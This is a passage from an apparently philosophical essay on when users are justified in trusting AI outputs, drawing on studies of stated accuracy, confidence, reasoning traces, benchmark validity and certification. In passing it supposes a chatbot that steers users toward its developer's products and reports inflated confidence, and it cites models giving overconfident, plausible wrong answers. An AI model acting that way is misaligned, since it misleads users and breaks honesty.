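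Halfway through, participants learned that the model had got 80% of the cases so far right. The stated accuracy had explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched, but afterwards it explained only about 1.4%. In a second experiment, with 757 people, some participants learned that the model had got only 55% right. After that, it made no significant difference whether they had originally read 60% or 90%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, confirmed that the model's observed record changed how often participants followed it. These laypeople treated the stated accuracy as evidence that could be outweighed by experience, which is sensible because a model may do worse on new cases than it did in testing.

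None of this shows that people got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, whether or not it was right, and people could not have told from a single figure for overall accuracy which predictions were wrong. Someone who can't identify the wrong predictions will be right 90% of the time if she always follows a 90% accurate model, but only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) if she rejects one prediction in ten at random to match its error rate.

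People may use accuracy figures badly because they do not understand them. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether analogies help. In their first study, 281 people judged ten loan applications each, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, a second also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read both that figure and an analogy, for instance that the system was about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast. The analogies did not make people better at following the system when it was right and their own judgment when it was wrong. A second study, with 248 people, got the same result.

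He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own ability. In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice got only 43% of the loan decisions right. In the main study, the system was right about six of the ten applications, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 60%. That is below the stated 75% but above the pilot group's score. A user who fully understands an accuracy figure can still misuse it if she misjudges how well she would do alone.

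### Calibrated confidence

Many systems also attach a confidence figure to each answer, which could help a user decide which answers to doubt. Stated confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the answers are right. Suppose a chatbot answers 50 drug questions with 95% confidence and another 50 with 60% confidence. Its confidence is calibrated if about 95% of the first set and about 60% of the second are correct.

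Calibration alone does not make the figures useful. If the chatbot stated 77.5% confidence in every answer, it would still be calibrated, but the user could not tell which answers to doubt. If it stated 99% for the first set and 90% for the second, it would be overconfident about both, but a user who knew this could still learn which set to check.

Stated confidence, like any other reliability signal, may not match how reliable an answer is. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite earlier work which found that language models are often overconfident, especially on tasks that need specialist knowledge. Checking for drug interactions is one such task.

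Even well-calibrated confidence improves a user's accuracy only if she has a more accurate source to replace the low-confidence answers. Suppose she accepts the 50 high-confidence answers. If she replaces the other 50 with her own guesses, half of which are right, her overall accuracy falls from 77.5% to 72.5%. If she asks a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time, it rises to 96.5%. She relies less on the less reliable answers in both cases, but she ends up with more true beliefs only in the second.

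### Dorsch and Deroy: is communicating reliability enough?

The philosophers John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy argued in 2024 that it is enough for AI systems to be reliable and to communicate how reliable they are, and that they do not need to be morally trustworthy. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives reports of child mistreatment a risk score to help child-welfare staff decide which to investigate.

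For Dorsch and Deroy, a morally trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons. They argue that present AI systems cannot do this, since they neither understand moral norms nor feel motivated by them. They add that the ability would not help the staff anyway. The danger is that a risk score may be wrong, and a perfectly moral adviser who knew little about the causes of neglect would still give bad advice. Moral trust is useful when nobody knows how good someone is at a task, as when a person lets her partner cut her hair for the first time. But developers can compare a screening tool's predictions with known outcomes and measure how reliable it is. (Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems for which such outcomes exist.)

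Dorsch and Deroy therefore propose that the tool report its confidence in each risk score and explain that confidence. Staff could then treat a score of 18 out of 20 differently depending on whether the confidence was 20% or 80%. They also suggest using the F1 score to measure confidence, but this seems to be a mistake. An F1 score combines two measures of how well a system did on a whole test, so it is the same for every case and can't show which cases to doubt. The probabilities that some systems calculate for individual cases, which they also mention, are better suited.

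In support, Dorsch and Deroy cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They say that confidence scores helped people adjust their reliance and make more accurate decisions. Palod and colleagues say that the scores in the same experiment calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. Like Dorsch and Deroy, He and colleagues report better reliance, since people switched more often to predictions with high confidence. Better reliance is therefore the safer finding, and the example of the guessing user shows how reliance can improve without decisions becoming more accurate. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's confidence changed how accurate people believed it to be, but that its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence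 on whether people followed it.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review evidence that people judge AI systems on whether they seem ethical and sincere, as well as on performance. For example, people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see them as less moral than human soldiers, even though such weapons could be more efficient. This evidence does not refute Dorsch and Deroy, whose claim is about what users need, but it suggests that accuracy is not all that matters. A chatbot could be right about every drug interaction and still steer users toward its developer's own products, and its confidence figures would not reveal this.

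On the narrower question of whether two drugs are safe together, Dorsch and Deroy seem right that the system's moral character is irrelevant. But somebody has to measure the system's reliability and report it honestly, and a developer could attach "95%" to every answer to attract customers. Dorsch and Deroy could accept that the people behind a figure must be trustworthy, since they deny only that the system must be. The user then needs a reason to trust those people, and communicating reliability does not by itself give her one.

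### Explanations and visible reasoning

Many chatbots now show users a *reasoning trace*, the text that a model produces before its final answer, or a summary of one. Palod and colleagues tested whether such texts help people who can't solve a problem themselves. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave each person eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

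| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |

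Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not fit this conclusion well, because people who saw the full trace accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, and accepted many more right ones. They also told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided arguments did. The two-sided arguments did make people more cautious, which is valuable when accepting a wrong answer could be fatal. With only about 200 judgments in each group, even the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% could easily be chance.

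After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a full trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Participants most often found the one-sided arguments helpful, although a different model had written them after the answer was produced. So a user may feel that she understands why an answer is right when she has only read a persuasive text, and she can't rely on that feeling to tell her whether she has met the understanding requirement.

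Lack and colleagues explain the appeal of visible reasoning by its resemblance to human thought. A text that begins "First, I identify the relevant variables" encourages people to see the system as a thinker. They argue that people defer to it when they also believe that it knows more or judges better than they do, since people do not defer to every human thinker. Their argument is conceptual, and the results for full traces give it only mixed support. Lack and colleagues allow that a system can be a legitimate authority for a task if the user understands what it can and cannot do. For instance, a researcher may reasonably let a chatbot summarise articles she has chosen if she knows that it does not check whether they are true.

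Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of harm. Their 162 participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an explanation written by a language model. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%). But the explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% in the full-article group and 64.7% in the paragraph group.

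The similar overall scores hide a large difference in discrimination. If 30% of the answers were wrong in each group, the averages imply roughly the following:

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 89% |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 91% |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 79% |

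The group with explanations did well overall because most of the answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. If half the answers had been wrong and people had judged them in the same way, this group would have been correct only about 69% of the time, compared with about 82% for the other groups. A correct judgment took them 25 seconds on average, compared with 33 seconds for people given paragraphs and 46 seconds for people given the full article. People given paragraphs told right answers from wrong ones about as well as those given the full article.

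The result reflects less badly on the participants given the instructions they received. Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The prompt actually asked the model to justify the answer, although the model sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. Participants therefore had testimony that the explanation was an independent check when it mostly was not. They were in a similar position to the careful user whom forgers deceived with a false audit.

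### Warnings and descriptions of errors

Many products warn users that the AI can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on whether people notice false answers and find that such general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, interventions focused on the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

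One would expect this if a general warning gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another. At best it makes people rely less on all of them. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and letting it affect a decision, any of which a person can do without the others. They note that most studies measure only the effect on decisions. So if a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it or took it seriously but had no way to check the answer.

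More specific help seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues report a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling users where an AI system tended to fail helped them detect errors and decide when to rely on the system, in three different areas. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Unlike sources, which make an answer easier to check, an explanation may only make it seem complete.

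To test whether the understanding requirement has practical value, researchers would have to teach one group *why* a signal tracks competence and another only *that* it does. For example, one group could learn that the testers write fresh questions and hide them from developers, while the other learns only the pass rates. Both groups would then judge answers from certified and uncertified systems, including some on topics outside the test. A literature search turned up no such experiment, though one may exist. He and colleagues came closest, but they explained what an accuracy figure means, not why it is a good guide. Cabrera's participants learned where a system fails, which someone can know without understanding why.

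### From habits to justification

Even if nearly everyone accepts an answer once it comes with a fluent explanation, that does not show whether they are justified. For a process reliabilist, justification depends on how often the habit leads to true beliefs, which varies with where people use it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where the researchers had chosen to make 30% of the answers wrong, about 79% of the answers accepted by readers of the explanations were true. If only 5% had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, about 97% of the answers they accepted would have been true, compared with 98% or 99% in the other groups.

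An internalist would instead look at the participants' reasons, and may say that those who mistakenly believed a second AI had checked the answers were still justified.

The experiments reveal little about how people reason. Someone who follows a model more often after reading "90% accurate" may have used that figure as a premise, or the high number may have made her feel more confident. These cases differ under the explicit-inference requirement, but her answers would look the same in both. Experiments would also give limited support to defenders of the understanding requirement. If teaching people why a signal works made them better at spotting errors, that would be a good reason to teach them, but a reliabilist could still deny that justification requires the lesson, as in Herbert's redundancy challenge.

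Learning of these results can, however, change what a user is justified in believing. If she knows that people often accept wrong answers after reading a persuasive explanation, she has reason to doubt that feeling convinced by an answer shows it is true. This is a possible undercutting defeater, and its strength depends on how closely her situation resembles the experiments. She might remove it by checking the leaflet, but not by rereading the explanation.

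## 2021 to 2026: whether benchmark scores track competence

A user who has learned to distrust persuasive explanations may look at the chatbot's benchmark score instead. Suppose its product page reports 95% on a test of medical questions, and she wants to know whether one answer about her two drugs is right. Inferring from the score that the answer is right takes several steps, any of which can fail even if the others are sound.

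### Four steps from a score to an answer

Exam designers have long had the same problem. A university that admits foreign applicants on an English test wants to know how they will follow lectures, and the test shows only how they dealt with one set of questions. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) describes the approach of Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, who identified at least three inferences that people make from a test score: scoring, generalisation and extrapolation. Researchers who applied his approach to the English test TOEFL added further steps, including one for how people use the score. For the chatbot's user, the steps would be:

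1. *Scoring.* The score correctly records how well the chatbot answered the test questions.
2. *Generalisation.* The chatbot would have scored about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. *Extrapolation.* It does about as well on the questions that people really ask.
4. *Use.* This user, who words her own question and interprets the answer herself, ends up with a true belief.

(Machine-learning researchers use "generalisation" differently, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out. They mean an ability of the model, while Kane meant that the results would hold up in other test settings.)

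Kane treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this to machine learning. It recommends that researchers state exactly what they want to infer from a score, specify the conditions under which that inference is valid, and then argue that those conditions hold. A score may be good evidence that one chatbot knows more pharmacology than another but poor evidence that a particular answer is right.

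If the user is 90% sure of each of the four conditions, given the ones before it, she can be only about 66% sure (0.9⁴) that all of them hold. If one fails, the answer might still be right, but the score would no longer give her a reason to think so.

Kane's approach doesn't settle who needs to have the argument. Even under the justified-link requirement, the user might get her reason to trust the score from someone who has examined the benchmark.

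### Marking and choosing the questions

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of *construct validity*, which is how well a score supports claims about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from whatever data were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. These figures involve some judgment, since pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on the same papers. Benchmarks published since 2024 may be better.

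Scoring methods can mark correct answers wrong. In the review, 81% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match with the key. This method could reject "paracetamol" because the key has "acetaminophen", another name for the same drug. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular answer format, so a model could give the correct medical answer and still be marked wrong for its formatting.

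A score that counts only correct answers also treats refusals and wrong answers as equally bad. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a study by Zhou and colleagues that separated correct answers, wrong answers and refusals in three families of language models. Models that developers had adapted to follow instructions were more often right, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, and human participants overlooked some of the errors. Suppose one chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest, while another answers 92 correctly and gets eight wrong. The second chatbot would score higher, but a user who believes every answer would form eight false beliefs with it and none with the first.

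A benchmark score can fail to generalise even when every answer is marked correctly. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show how a model would do with awkward ones. Scores can also depend on how a prompt is formatted. Zhao cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

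A test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how much results can depend on the choice of questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the system 60 short patient descriptions, in 16 versions each, and asked how urgently each patient needed care. Four descriptions were of clear emergencies, covering only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The system recommended the emergency department in 31 of the 64 responses to these four. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it never underestimated the urgency in 128 responses.

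| Emergencies in the test | Responses that recommended emergency care |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 4 of 32 (12.5%) |
| Diabetic complication | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Both | 31 of 64 (48%) |
| Four textbook emergencies | 128 of 128 (100%) |
| All six conditions | 159 of 192 (83%) |

A tester who had used only textbook cases would therefore have reported a perfect score for emergencies. The 48% figure is also uncertain, because the 64 responses cover only two conditions, and repeating a case with the patient's race or sex changed does not add another.

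Comparing benchmarks is one way to check whether a result generalises. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two standard criteria. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate (*convergent validity*), and the pattern of scores should separate that ability from others (*discriminant validity*). If models that did well on one test of mathematical reasoning did no better than other models on a second, it would be very unlikely that both tests measured that ability. But agreement between tests is weak evidence if they share questions, because their scores are then not independent. In the review by Bean and colleagues, about 43% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones.

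### A chatbot alone and a chatbot with its users

Most medical benchmarks present the patient's complaint as a tidy case that already contains the important facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that such cases do not test the earlier stage, in which a doctor finds those facts by questioning the patient. Much of the work of diagnosis happens at that stage. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A test case may also include facts that a patient at home cannot supply. ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy was 77.9% when the descriptions included findings such as laboratory results and vital signs, but 54.6% when they gave only symptoms and history.

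The largest documented gap between how language models perform on tests and how they perform in use comes from a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, name the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

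| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario, named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The table shows that information was lost at two points. Participants often left out important symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models made about two suggestions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants' final choices were only slightly better, at 39%. People without a chatbot did significantly better at naming a relevant condition. The groups did not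 differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, which the models on their own had identified only 56% of the time.

Neither of the usual tests, benchmark questions and simulated patients, would have predicted this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it on the matching scenario succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, more often than real people did, and their results on a scenario did not predict how people would do on it.

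For a process reliabilist, the trial shows that the benchmark score measures the wrong process. Participants formed their beliefs by describing symptoms, reading a reply and choosing among its suggestions. That process produced a correct belief about a third of the time, however well the model could do alone. The gap between the model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with a user may be smaller in the drug case, because the user already has a specific question that names two drugs. But she could still leave out her kidney disease, and the chatbot's answer would then not take it into account.

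People took part in the trial between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are old. A literature search found no repeat with newer ones. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) was open to Google Health App users in the United States. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an assistant that guides people through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the assistant as more comprehensive, and its users more often felt prepared. This suggests that a better-designed conversation could reduce the first loss, but neither result shows whether people ended up with true beliefs.

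Studies of medical students have had mixed results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on set cases, and those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one disease, 85% of the students with the model put the correct diagnosis first, while none of the others identified it. But in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, teams with a model were neither faster nor more accurate in simulated emergencies, and in three of the 18 scenarios every team with the model chose a wrong answer. Whether a model improves its users' decisions depends on the user and the situation as well as the model.

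### Over which questions must a chatbot be reliable?

Reliabilists face a further problem that careful testing would not remove, which is that they have to specify which cases count when they measure how reliable a process is. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that AI systems make this problem hard to ignore. A program that names the object in a photograph may be over 90% accurate on pictures its developer held back from training, but it can do very badly over the full range of pictures that somebody could give it. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested such a program on vehicles in unusual positions, and it misidentified them in 97% of the possible poses, for example by classifying an overturned school bus as a snowplough.

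If the program's reliability is measured over every possible picture, the program is unreliable, and nobody is justified in believing its output even about an ordinary photograph. Buijsman finds that implausible and thinks people can get justified beliefs from such systems in circumstances where the systems work well. But measuring reliability over only the developer's test pictures is no better, since they may leave out many ordinary cases.

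Buijsman argues against treating this as the generality problem and describing the user's process more narrowly, as "believing the program about upright vehicles". The user sees only the output and does the same thing with it every time, Buijsman replies, so nothing in her thinking separates one narrow process from another. If any factor that affects accuracy could divide a process, the division would go on until each process contained only successes or only failures. Jack Lyons gives the example of someone who multiplies by adding. "Adding to work out 2 × 2" always gives the right answer, but the person is not justified in believing it.

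Buijsman therefore defines the process broadly but restricts the cases used to judge its reliability. These cases should involve similar beliefs, and inputs similar to the one the system actually received. They must still cover a reasonably wide range, and the system's success within that range must not be an accident. For example, software that guessed people's gender from photographs was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65% accurate for the group with the worst results. On his view, the same user could be justified in believing the software's output about one photograph but not about another.

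This seems right for the photographs, but it depends on which cases count as "similar". Someone with worsening asthma might compare her case with the other asthma attacks in the test of ChatGPT Health, where the system was right in 4 of 32 responses, or with all six kinds of emergency, where it was right 83% of the time. A doctor might say the first comparison is better because urgency in both asthma cases depends on how the attack is developing. The patient has no way of knowing that. An externalist doesn't require her to, but she then can't tell whether she is justified in trusting the system.

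### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao approaches the question from software engineering, where reliability is the probability that a system will do what its users require under stated conditions. It depends on the *operational profile*, which is what people ask of the system and how often. Two people running the same program can therefore have different chances of encountering its faults. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

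A benchmark of deliberately difficult questions is good at finding faults, but its score can be a poor guide to how often a user will encounter them. The score may understate the model's reliability for someone who asks easy questions. In one evaluation that Zhao reports, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tests and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability changed considerably with the assumed mix of the two.

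An invented example shows what this means for the user. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of routine drug questions right but only 50% of rare ones. On a benchmark that is four-fifths routine, it will score

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

If four-fifths of a user's questions are about rare drugs, it will be right for her only

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%

of the time. Now add a second chatbot that gets 80% of both kinds right:

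| | Benchmark score | Accuracy for the user with rare questions |
|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 86% | 59% |
| Second chatbot | 80% | 80% |

The first chatbot has the higher score, but the second is much better for her. If most chatbots on the market differed in the same way, high scores would track competence for people with ordinary questions but steer this user toward systems that are worse for her. The earlier calculation with certificates assumed that a system was either competent or incompetent for everyone, but a system can be competent for one user and not for another.

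Zhao adds that users differ in what they require and how they phrase their questions. He proposes replacing general scores with narrow claims about a named version, a defined group of users and a stated period. In his example, a company accepts a customer-service system for billing disputes only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures will occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The company could meet this standard by testing 119 conversations drawn independently from its customers' real use and finding no serious failures. Finding out what customers really ask and judging each conversation correctly are harder than the arithmetic. Zhao presents his proposal as a research programme, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

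Zhao's measure and Buijsman's can give different results for the same belief. Suppose two users ask a chatbot about the same rare drug, but one mostly asks routine questions and the other mostly asks rare ones. On Zhao's measure, the chatbot is 86% reliable for the first user, if her questions resemble the benchmark, and 59% reliable for the second. On Buijsman's, which counts only questions similar to the one asked, it is 50% reliable for both. Buijsman's measure is better for judging this one belief, because the first user's easy questions don't make the answer to her hard one more likely to be right. Zhao's is better for choosing a chatbot for each user.

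A product page could help by publishing the two rates separately. A user would then know that the chatbot is right about half the time on rare drugs, even without knowing why, and could treat those answers with caution. But she would have to recognise that her drug is rare.

### What persists from one case to the next

Similar cases are hardest to identify when a case is unusual. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis. A score of 95% on a diagnosis benchmark is some reason to trust the model, but it could have achieved that score partly through shortcuts that fail on this patient. The doctor could instead check how the model did with similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has, and she consulted the model to find that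 out.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a past record alone cannot support trust in a new case, because something that produced the earlier successes must persist and be at work again. They look for it inside the model, and argue that asking what makes the model's workings trustworthy is in effect asking whether it understands the disease. That question may not have a simple yes or no answer. Research on the inner workings of language models suggests that many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output, so a model may contain a sound method and still produce an answer by a poor one. Queloz and Beckmann would trust an output when sound mechanisms control it and the model reliably uses them where they apply.

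It is hard to deny that something persists across a record of successes, since otherwise they would be coincidences. But that doesn't mean the doctor must know what it is. Goldman's eclipse-watchers reasonably rely on the astronomer's method without knowing what that method is. The doctor's problem is that she cannot tell whether the model's methods cover cases like her patient's.

External tests can sometimes reveal whether a system responds to the right features. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a patient with suicidal thoughts in versions with and without a set of normal laboratory results, which did not change the severity of the case. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-support message in all 16 versions without the results and in none of the 16 with them. This showed, without any inspection of the system's internals, that something other than severity was controlling the message. Passing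 many such tests would be some evidence that a system responds to the right features, though testers can only vary the details they think of.

Queloz and Beckmann also ask about the *model's* understanding, not the user's. A doctor could learn from specialists that a model uses a sound method for a certain group of diseases. She would then know that their report was good evidence, but she might know very little about why.

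### When conditions change

The best argument for the understanding requirement starts from the fact that a good signal can stop working:

1. A score that tracks competence now will stop tracking it if certain conditions change.
2. A user who knows only *that* it tracks competence cannot tell which changes matter.
3. A user who knows *why* it does can tell.
4. A user is justified in relying on a score only if she could tell when to stop.
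5. So she is justified only if she knows why the score tracks competence.

Step 1 is well supported. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, systems that had accurately forecast demand for products became highly inaccurate because people suddenly bought different things. Fraud detectors that treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious also became less accurate. The system itself may also change. Zhao cites research that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart, and lists parts of a service that a developer can alter, from the model to the instructions and filters around it.

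Step 2 fails if somebody gives the user a list of the conditions. A person who knows no chemistry can throw away tablets that have passed their expiry date. A score could come with a note that it applies only to one version of the chatbot, to adults and to common drugs, and a user could follow the note without knowing the reasons for these limits. But nobody can list every change in advance. A fraud detector's instructions probably wouldn't have mentioned a pandemic, and a person who knew what the detector looked for could have seen the problem coming.

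Step 3 overstates how much a user gains from understanding why a score is reliable. She may know why an update could make the score worthless and still not notice that the developer updated the chatbot last night. She may also need to understand the subject being tested. If she knew that testers had used textbook emergencies, she would realise that the score might not cover unusual ones, but she would still need medical knowledge to recognise her own asthma attack as an unusual emergency.

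Step 4 is the weakest step as it stands. A person who reads a working thermometer is justified in believing that it is 20 degrees even if she would not notice a fault that made it read two degrees too high. Being able to detect a failure makes her more likely to be right over the years, but it doesn't obviously make today's belief better justified. A defender could make the weaker claim that she must not ignore changes she already knows about, which is part of the no-defeater demand.

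The argument still has value after this retreat, because understanding why a signal works can help a user recognise an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the signal is reliable. Suppose two users read that the questions from a famous medical benchmark have been on a public website for a year. The first knows that a high score is good evidence only if the model has not seen the questions, so she now has a reason to doubt the score. The second knows only that the score has been a good guide, and sees nothing worrying in the report. It would be odd if the second user stayed justified simply because she knew less. A reliabilist can avoid that result if trusting high scores has in fact become unreliable, since neither user is then justified. But if the report is false and the score is still a reliable guide, the reliabilist may have to say that only the first user has lost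 her justification.

A warning from someone else would give the second user the same doubt. If a pharmacist or newspaper she trusts tells her that the score no longer means much, she has a reason to stop relying on it and needs no idea how benchmarks work. Even the absence of a warning can be evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the score will become worthless this year, and that if it does, a watchdog will discover this and reach her 90% of the time. If the watchdog never gives false alarms and she hears nothing, the chance that the score is worthless falls to

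(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1%.

If the watchdog would reach her only 30% of the time, the figure is about 7%, and hearing nothing has reassured her very little. (All these figures are invented.)

So the reply works well where warnings are prompt and reach the people who need them. Whoever issues them still has to understand why the score works, and independent auditors are obvious candidates. The user needs at most a reason to expect a warning, which falls under the justified-link requirement, with the watchdog as the source. An externalist may not require even that reason, provided the warnings would in fact come.

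Warnings are less useful when the change is in the user's own question. An auditor doesn't know that a user has moved from asking about painkillers to asking about a rare heart drug, or that she takes a third medicine she hasn't mentioned. A user who understands what the test covered may be the only person able to notice the problem. But she could also follow a general instruction to list everything she takes and to call a pharmacist about any drug the test did not include, without knowing the reason for either step.

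## 2024 to 2026: certification in place of the user's own assessment

A user who waits for an auditor's warning relies on somebody else to judge the system. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that most users have no better option. Schmidt and Blatt accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism, that a reliable system can justify belief even if nobody understands how it works, but they think the theory takes too little account of the system's users and the consequences of the system's errors.

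### "Door, 100%"

Their example is a rescue robot from the KIARA research project. A police officer steers it by remote control through a dangerous place, such as a suspected bomb laboratory, while it measures radiation. Software written by perhaps hundreds of developers helps it recognise objects, and the officer's screen might show one labelled "door, 100%".

An inexperienced officer may conclude that the object is definitely a door, while someone who knows how such software fails will be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt infer that the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another. Justification therefore depends on the reliability of the whole process, which includes both the software's accuracy and what the user does with the output.

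A trained officer who also looks at the camera picture can reject some false labels, much as a careful chatbot user can reject some wrong answers. She may then be right often enough to be justified in believing the labels she accepts, even when an officer who uses the same robot and believes every label is not justified.

Schmidt and Blatt therefore want certifiers to examine the operators' training as well as the robot. The officer must know, for example, that the radiation map detects only radiation from solid objects, so a contaminated laboratory may look clear. She does not need to know the physics behind this limit or why the robot's certificate is reliable. Nobody trains the public to use a medical chatbot, so a certifier would have to test it with untrained people. Testing the chatbot alone would have missed most of the errors in the British trial, where participants did far worse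 than the models they consulted.

### Higher stakes, higher standards

Schmidt and Blatt hold that the process must be more reliable when an error would be more serious. They use a well-known pair of cases about a driver who wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday. He sees long queues, remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays, and drives home. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open the next day. If a late deposit would be disastrous, many would say he doesn't know until he has checked the opening hours, although his evidence is the same.

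The police officer should not send anyone into a room without a further check, even if the stakes affect only what a person should do and not what she is justified in believing. But Schmidt and Blatt add that higher stakes also call for more elaborate *reasons*, so a seal that is reason enough to trust a recipe chatbot may not be reason enough to trust a chatbot that answers questions about drugs.

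The harm also depends on the kind of error. In an invented example, testers try the radiation map in 1,000 rooms, 50 of which are contaminated. It flags 40 of the contaminated rooms and ten of the clean ones, so it classifies 98% of the rooms correctly. But it misses one contaminated room in five, and about 1% of the rooms it shows as clear are contaminated. A certificate for "98% accuracy" would include neither figure, and the officer needs the second to decide whether to believe that a room is safe.

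### What a user achieves by citing a certificate

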